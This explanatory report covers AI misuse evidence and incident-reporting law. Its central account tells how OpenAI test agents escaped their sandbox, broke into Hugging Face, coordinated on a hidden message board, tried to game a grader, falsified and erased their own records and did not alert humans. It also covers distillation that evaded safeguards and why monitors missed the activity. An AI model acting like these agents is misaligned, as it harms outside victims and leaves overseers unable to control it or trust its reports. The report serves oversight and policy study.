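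Distillation is easier to notice because it usually takes many requests. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic looks for such campaigns using classifiers and account metadata that shows irregular activity. It then tries to identify the organization responsible, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

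A company can also obtain the same material without sending any requests. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded ordinary users' conversations with Claude. Logs show only what a rival copied, not what its new model can do. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Someone would have to test the new model to learn whether this had happened.

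A company has the best chance of acting early against influence operations, because it may see the material before the public does. A French advertising agency used the 70 news websites to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic says it shut the operation down before the sites built a real audience. Fraud can be harder to recognize. In two weeks of April 2026, a network of dating apps that advertised its service as fully human used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

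In some cases, the user no longer needed Claude by the time Anthropic intervened. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it, as The Next Web noted. A team in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that worked offline.

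### No cases on the strongest models

Only one case of misuse, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos-class models. Yet Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as showing that models can find and exploit software weaknesses almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. A regulator that ranked Anthropic's models by the number of misuse cases would therefore have put them in the wrong order for cyber capability.

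The clean record has several possible explanations. The general public cannot use Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so few people had a chance to misuse them. Fable is available to the public, but it launched partway through the period and has stricter safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. The bird flu researcher's reliance on old models also suggests that safeguards steer users away from newer ones. Both cases are evidence about the safeguards, but a regulator would still need to know what Fable could do if somebody got around them or stole the weights.

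Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, though this is somewhat less likely for Fable than for its other models because the 30-day retention rule applies to Fable. But when Fable's safeguards detect a cybersecurity question, they pass it to a less capable model, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Some people who tried to misuse Fable may therefore appear in the logs as users of the less capable model.

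The absence of cases supports the narrower conclusion that the attackers Anthropic caught did not need its best models and did serious damage with the others.

### The 832 banned accounts

Because hand-picked cases cannot show a trend, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

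Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used it to write malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

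These percentages describe the accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and could document in enough detail to classify, not all attackers who use AI. Someone who asks for malware in plain words is probably easier to catch than someone who asks for it in many harmless-looking pieces, so 67.3% probably overstates the share of misuse that consists of writing malware.

The rise in risk could also come partly from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. This effect could be large. Suppose a third of malicious accounts were medium risk or higher throughout the year, the rest were low risk, and Anthropic at first caught both groups at the same rate. If it then became two and a half times as likely to catch the riskier accounts, their share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to about 56% without any change among the attackers. The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers,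 so improving a classifier could change both the scores and which accounts get caught.

Guru and colleagues have some further evidence that the attackers did change. Searching for valid accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common between the two halves of the year, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This is consistent with attackers shifting their use of AI to the later stages of an attack, but the figures come from the same banned accounts and could reflect the same improvements in detection.

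The study also shows how a standard reporting form could omit the most important information. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because its software let Claude carry out one step after another with little human help. The MITRE catalogue has no entry for this, so the group would have looked fairly ordinary to a regulator that collected only lists of techniques.

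### What outsiders can check

Basu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that AI companies are becoming unlikely intelligence agencies. As with intelligence agencies, the public sees their conclusions but not most of the underlying evidence. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, estimates how much its model helped, and judges whether its response worked. It also competes with several of the companies it accuses of distillation.

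Outsiders can check some details, but the report on the 2025 espionage campaign contained no network addresses or file names that other security teams could look for in their own systems. The September 2026 report gives such details for many of its cases, and other organizations had found parts of the same activity. In July, for example, Microsoft had described a Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. This kind of evidence can confirm that an attack happened, but it usually can't show that Claude did the work.

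AI's contribution is even harder to verify. Anthropic looks at how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its logs do not show how the same people would have done without AI. It judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, and that the cyber attackers used familiar methods at much lower cost. Those are informed opinions from people who read the conversations, but a regulator with only the published report could not test them.

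Anthropic explains why it limits what it publishes. It withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries because it does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and identifying them could put them at risk. It removes descriptions of how users evade safeguards so that others cannot copy the methods. It also says that it shares intelligence with governments and other companies, which may be able to compare it with their own. Tamkin and colleagues also mention a commercial reason, that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data.

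Anthropic agrees that, for usage data in general, real oversight requires outside researchers who ask their own questions and publish their findings. It hopes to expand its pilot, although it found the work slow and costly. The public would learn a good deal about ordinary use from more studies of this kind, but no one could use them to verify a misuse case, because the researchers see only summaries.

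## Case reports from inside AI companies: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Users initiated the misuse cases that Anthropic published. In July 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) attacked a company without being asked to. During a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, they got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices and published a third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three organizations worked from different records and learned very different things.

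### What Hugging Face could see

The break-in took place over a weekend, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face uses language models to separate real threats from routine activity in its security logs, and this system flagged the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on July 13 and told the public on July 16.

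Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the agents ran on, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both suggestions were wrong, because most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on a commercial model whose cybersecurity classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the test. Hugging Face's disclosure also refers to "the attacker's agents", but no person was directing them.

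A regulator that read this disclosure would have had strong evidence of a dangerous capability within days of the attack. But it would not have known which developer to contact, and agents were still operating inside OpenAI's network at that point.

The evidence also came too late for Hugging Face. By OpenAI's later count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's response may not have stopped most of them. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, apparently because some outside process ended them. The attack had largely wound down by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

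### What OpenAI could see

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI's records were far more detailed than Hugging Face's and went back two months further. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

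OpenAI's technical report lists further signs. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test in which models have to break into pieces of software, and also found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the server down, and an investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. By July 8, the agents had built a new board.

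OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On July 17, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

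The two companies made the connection within about a day of the alert by comparing records that neither could have fully interpreted alone. Stein and colleagues had proposed that governments link incidents to usage data in roughly this way. But OpenAI started looking only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the companies might have taken much longer to find the link.

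In May and June, the reporting chain described earlier failed mostly at the recognition step. People at OpenAI noticed the message board at least twice before the attack, but they treated it as a technical problem, if they acted on it at all, and the information did not reach the people who needed it. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would probably not have produced a report at that stage, because nobody at OpenAI thought one had occurred. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

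The alerts came from general security tools, which monitor signals such as network traffic and account activity. The agents were meanwhile describing their plans in their written reasoning, but OpenAI had not given these tests the automated review that it uses for its public products.

### What the transcripts added

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigation therefore gives a good idea of what very full records of use can reveal without model access.

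About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal-only model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use. For much of the period, one agent acted as coordinator, handing out hundreds of assignments. Hugging Face's logs had shown a swarm of automated actions, but not how many agents were behind it or how they had organized themselves.

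The transcripts also showed that the agents did it to cheat on a test. A victim that loses credentials and private data would naturally suspect criminals or spies instead. Each ExploitGym task asks a model to use one particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

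Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes, because OpenAI was not running the check that worried them and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

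Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering. But of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

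Hugging Face's disclosure gave a regulator reason to look for a criminal, but the transcripts would lead it to examine how OpenAI trains and tests its models. They are direct evidence of a propensity, at least under these conditions. The conditions were unusual, though, since many of the agents had impossible tasks, large budgets and hundreds of other agents urging them on. GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, and these records cannot show how often it would behave this way for a customer, so somebody would have to test the model to find out.

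METR's agreement with OpenAI left out several questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that for a proper root-cause investigation, METR wants to run the models itself and try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wants complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to search the training data for similar incidents. Experiments that remove part of the training data would also help, by showing whether the behaviour changes.

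OpenAI itself searched the reasoning recorded during a training run that contributed to the internal-only model. It found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents both became more common as the run went on. Training had then reinforced the cheating. This is the best published evidence of where the behaviour came from, and it relied on training records that METR did not have. Both investigations depended on reasoning that people can read, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

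### How far to trust the records

OpenAI chose the first transcripts that the investigators saw, which numbered about 80. By the end of the first visit, there were about 285. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board to check how complete this set was. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

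For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and believed they had found the sources of six more. One miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of messages having no source in the final set, so the set was probably close to complete for the period it covered.

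The extra data changed the findings as well as making them more precise. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain a command or result that differs from what really happened. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, which would have left this undiscovered.

The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, meant to fool the grader, not human investigators. However, the automated scan missed some cases that METR already knew about, and a more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. Agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their records. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13, but in the following days they gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they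 could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The calculations about reporting in the theory section assumed that whatever produces the evidence cannot tamper with it, which is no longer a safe assumption for capable agents.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had labeled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6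 Sol had lied in its analysis.

This affects some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a text search, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers relies on a model's classification, but the messages on the board suggest an attack of about that size. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least secure, because it depends on a model detecting deception, and the model had missed it in a case the investigators checked.

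OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. It could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal-only model. METR says that, apart from redactions the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that, in writing the report, it considered that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, but a regulator with a legal right to the same records would not have had to weigh that risk.

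*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes what incident reports should include from what developers should keep and give investigators on request. In this case, no report of ordinary length could have contained what the investigators needed, so it mattered more that OpenAI had kept the transcripts and was willing to share them.

### Would OpenAI's production monitoring have caught it?

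OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, this counts in favour of usage telemetry, because a company that monitored its internal tests as closely as its products could have known about the attack while it was happening.

The claim is plausible. METR did not investigate it but thinks the cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face's experience also supports it. When the company first tried to analyse the attack using commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model. Safeguards that react to a log of the attack's commands would probably also have reacted to an agent writing them.

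Still, this is a company's retrospective judgement about how its own product would have performed. OpenAI improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation before it searched its training records, so the results of that search do not show what the monitor would have caught in June. A flag is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

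OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to turn off anything that blocks an answer, but not a monitor that only raises alerts. The main difficulty with monitoring was that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents assigned to break into software, and a classifier that flags hacking would have flagged nearly all of them. A useful monitor would have had to separate attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else. Production classifiers don't do this, but it should be feasible, because a test agent has no legitimate reason to access another company's servers.

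OpenAI says it is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning during research. This could close the gap inside OpenAI, but a regulator would still have few outside sources of information about models used only inside a company. Only a few OpenAI staff used the model behind the attack, so no customers or cloud hosts could report on its use. The agents left traces with other companies, including the one where they stored files, but the attack became public because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it. A few days later, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, and that attack had no outside victim who could report it.

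### Incidents that turned up in old records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found the three incidents mentioned earlier, spread across six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). All the exercises had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had made this untrue.

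Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company it was supposed to attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The third incident involved an internal research model. Meta has since said that one of its models also hacked a real system during testing.

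Anthropic already had the evidence of these incidents when OpenAI made its announcement, but nobody had looked for them. Its earlier silence was therefore almost no indication of whether its models did such things. The victims were not a dependable source either. Fiddler AI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Is Every AI Team's Cautionary Tale*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, says that two of the three organizations never noticed. If so, Hugging Face was unusual in noticing its attack.

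Anthropic assessed its incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic agreed to give METR access for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with METR. METR can therefore look for a wider pattern, which was out of scope at OpenAI.

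Anthropic then ran a much larger search, scanning 481 million transcripts, and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article notes that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it, and that finding out is expensive. A company that does not search may have nothing to report. In October 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had submitted real visa forms during tests. An immigration office that received one would see an odd application and would be unlikely to think of reporting it as an AI incident.

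Old records can also help a company check a gap in its monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Anthropic believes that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors whose staff had this unfiltered access. To find out whether anyone had misused it, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

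Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is fairly reassuring, though Sonnet 5 may have missed some misuse. Anthropic could check only because it still had the raw transcripts. It could not investigate a similar gap afterwards for business customers whose conversations it does not keep.

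### Faster AI research, a hazard without incidents

When AI speeds up AI research, no victim has logs that could reveal it, and it doesn't happen in any single transcript. The speedup could let models improve faster than companies and governments can prepare for them. METR tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmark results, the computing power used in training, headcount and the staff's use of AI.

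METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

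A faster rise in scores could have other causes, such as more staff or computing power. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, of the extra 0.9 in the rate of progress, AI contributed about 0.7. If the true rate is 1.4, AI contributed only about 0.3.

An outsider could attempt the first part of this calculation using public benchmark results, but only after Anthropic has released the models. The second part needs company information. METR used records of how much Anthropic's staff use AI, which are a kind of usage telemetry, but these would not have been enough by themselves. An outsider who saw only the usage could not tell whether researchers who doubled their use of AI had also doubled their progress.

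Access did not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) highlights the finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop further acceleration. This finding is arguably the most important one for a government, and among the hardest to judge from outside.

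Anthropic had already acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in its public risk report of August 2026, putting it below a factor of two, but this summary left out details from the private version, which METR had read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

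METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The sentence in the public report accurately stated the central estimate, but a regulator with only that sentence could not have known that the estimate was within a few percent of two.

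## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

The public found out about the July attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI decided to disclose it. Two other sources of information depend less on companies volunteering it. Researchers and volunteers collect incidents in public databases, and a few governments have begun to require reports of the most serious ones.

### How the databases work

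The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a published account, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. They group all reports of the same event under one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the collection when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, about five per incident. The number of reports therefore partly reflects how much press coverage incidents received.

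The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events by scanning the world's news with software instead of taking submissions. The software groups articles about the same event and classifies them. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its events from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker draws on the database, a regulator who sees the same trend in both has only one piece of evidence for it.

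CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this kind of collection "citizen reporting" because the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. In 2024 it found only two organizations actively collecting such reports for AI.

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Nobody knows how much of this rise reflects more harm per user. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by about a fifth. Journalists may also have become more likely to mention AI when they write about a fraud or a suicide.

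### Why they rarely record a capability

Deepfakes made for fraud, sexual abuse or political deception make up a large part of the recent entries. Other entries concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves, wrongful arrests after faulty face matches, and self-driving car crashes. All these cases have a victim with a reason to complain, and often a video or chat log that shows AI was involved.

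A company that loses data to AI-written malware also has reason to complain, but the malware may look like any other. The press would then report a hack, and the AI Incident Database's editors would have no reason to include it. The database accepts near misses in principle, but most happen inside companies, where journalists do not hear of them. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May was a near miss of this kind.

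Richards, Benn and Zilka accept the criticism that reliance on the media limits what researchers can learn from the database about why systems fail. They instead use the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to a failure. Press accounts also contain the mistakes of the people who first describe an event. For example, an editor working from Hugging Face's first disclosure would have copied the company's wrong guesses about the model behind the attack.

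Press reports of harm don't reveal a capability that nobody has used to cause harm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, says that one of these flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This important evidence about AI risk came from a developer testing its own model.

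### The legal duties in December 2026

No general US law requires a developer to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A bill in Congress would require it. Older rules cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when certain personal data leak. Companies do not have to explain what an AI model did in either kind of notice.

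California, New York and the EU have written rules specifically for AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares that law with New York's.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Death or injury after unauthorized access to a model's weights, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable public authority |
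| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | European AI Office |
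| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities of the country where the incident happened |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | An agent breaking through its operator's controls, or nearly doing so | None; voluntary | NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA |

Illinois has passed SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines New York's 72-hour deadline with essentially California's definition of an incident. Pozza, Scott and White call the shorter deadline a marked departure from the California law. The definition matters more than the deadline, because a company that decides an event does not qualify has no deadline to meet.

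California's incident rule applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must include the basic facts listed earlier, the reasons the event qualifies, and only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary. A regulator could learn from such a report that a serious incident had happened, but would have to ask many more questions to find out why.

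SB 53 also requires one kind of report even when no incident has occurred. Developers with revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could cover hazards that never reach a customer, including faster AI research. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much a summary can leave out without being false.

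Europe's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists its requirements: reporting deadlines set by severity, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. These updates suit AI incidents better than California's single short statement, since METR's investigators learned some of the most important facts only on their third visit.

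The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under amendments EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, the main rules for these systems start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty will have little practical effect before those dates. Even afterwards, it will mostly produce information about failures of particular applications, such as a tool that wrongly rejects patients, and little about what the underlying model could do elsewhere.

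### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is plainly right for most of SB 53's triggers. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured.

The catastrophic-harm trigger depends on both what the model does and how much harm results. The conduct the law lists includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far below that level. Under this trigger, a developer would not have to report its model's repeated break-ins to the state if the harm stayed under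 these limits.

Only the deception trigger requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and the agents tried to fool the grader without being prompted to.

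METR reported in late August, after the hearing, that some agents had falsified their records. This somewhat strengthens the case for a report, though OpenAI could reply that a test's grader is not one of its controls, or that small falsifications do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Assembly's background paper omits this reporting trigger from its summary of the law and describes only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. If the legislature's own staff overlooked the one trigger that could give early warning, companies may well overlook it too.

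The office defended the law, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but the legislature also wrote into SB 53 that incident reports should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge, and the July attack was a clear sign of one. Later incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

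New York's and Illinois's laws use nearly the same definition, so they probably would have made no difference had they been in force. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

OpenAI notified the European AI Office, though it may not have been required to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

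The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The European rule therefore did more than California's in this case, because the notice gave a regulator something to follow up. But the notice came after the attack, and it concerned an event that OpenAI had publicly announced on July 21, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have reported a similar attack that nobody outside the company had noticed.

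The federal definition would have fitted best. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the next day. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

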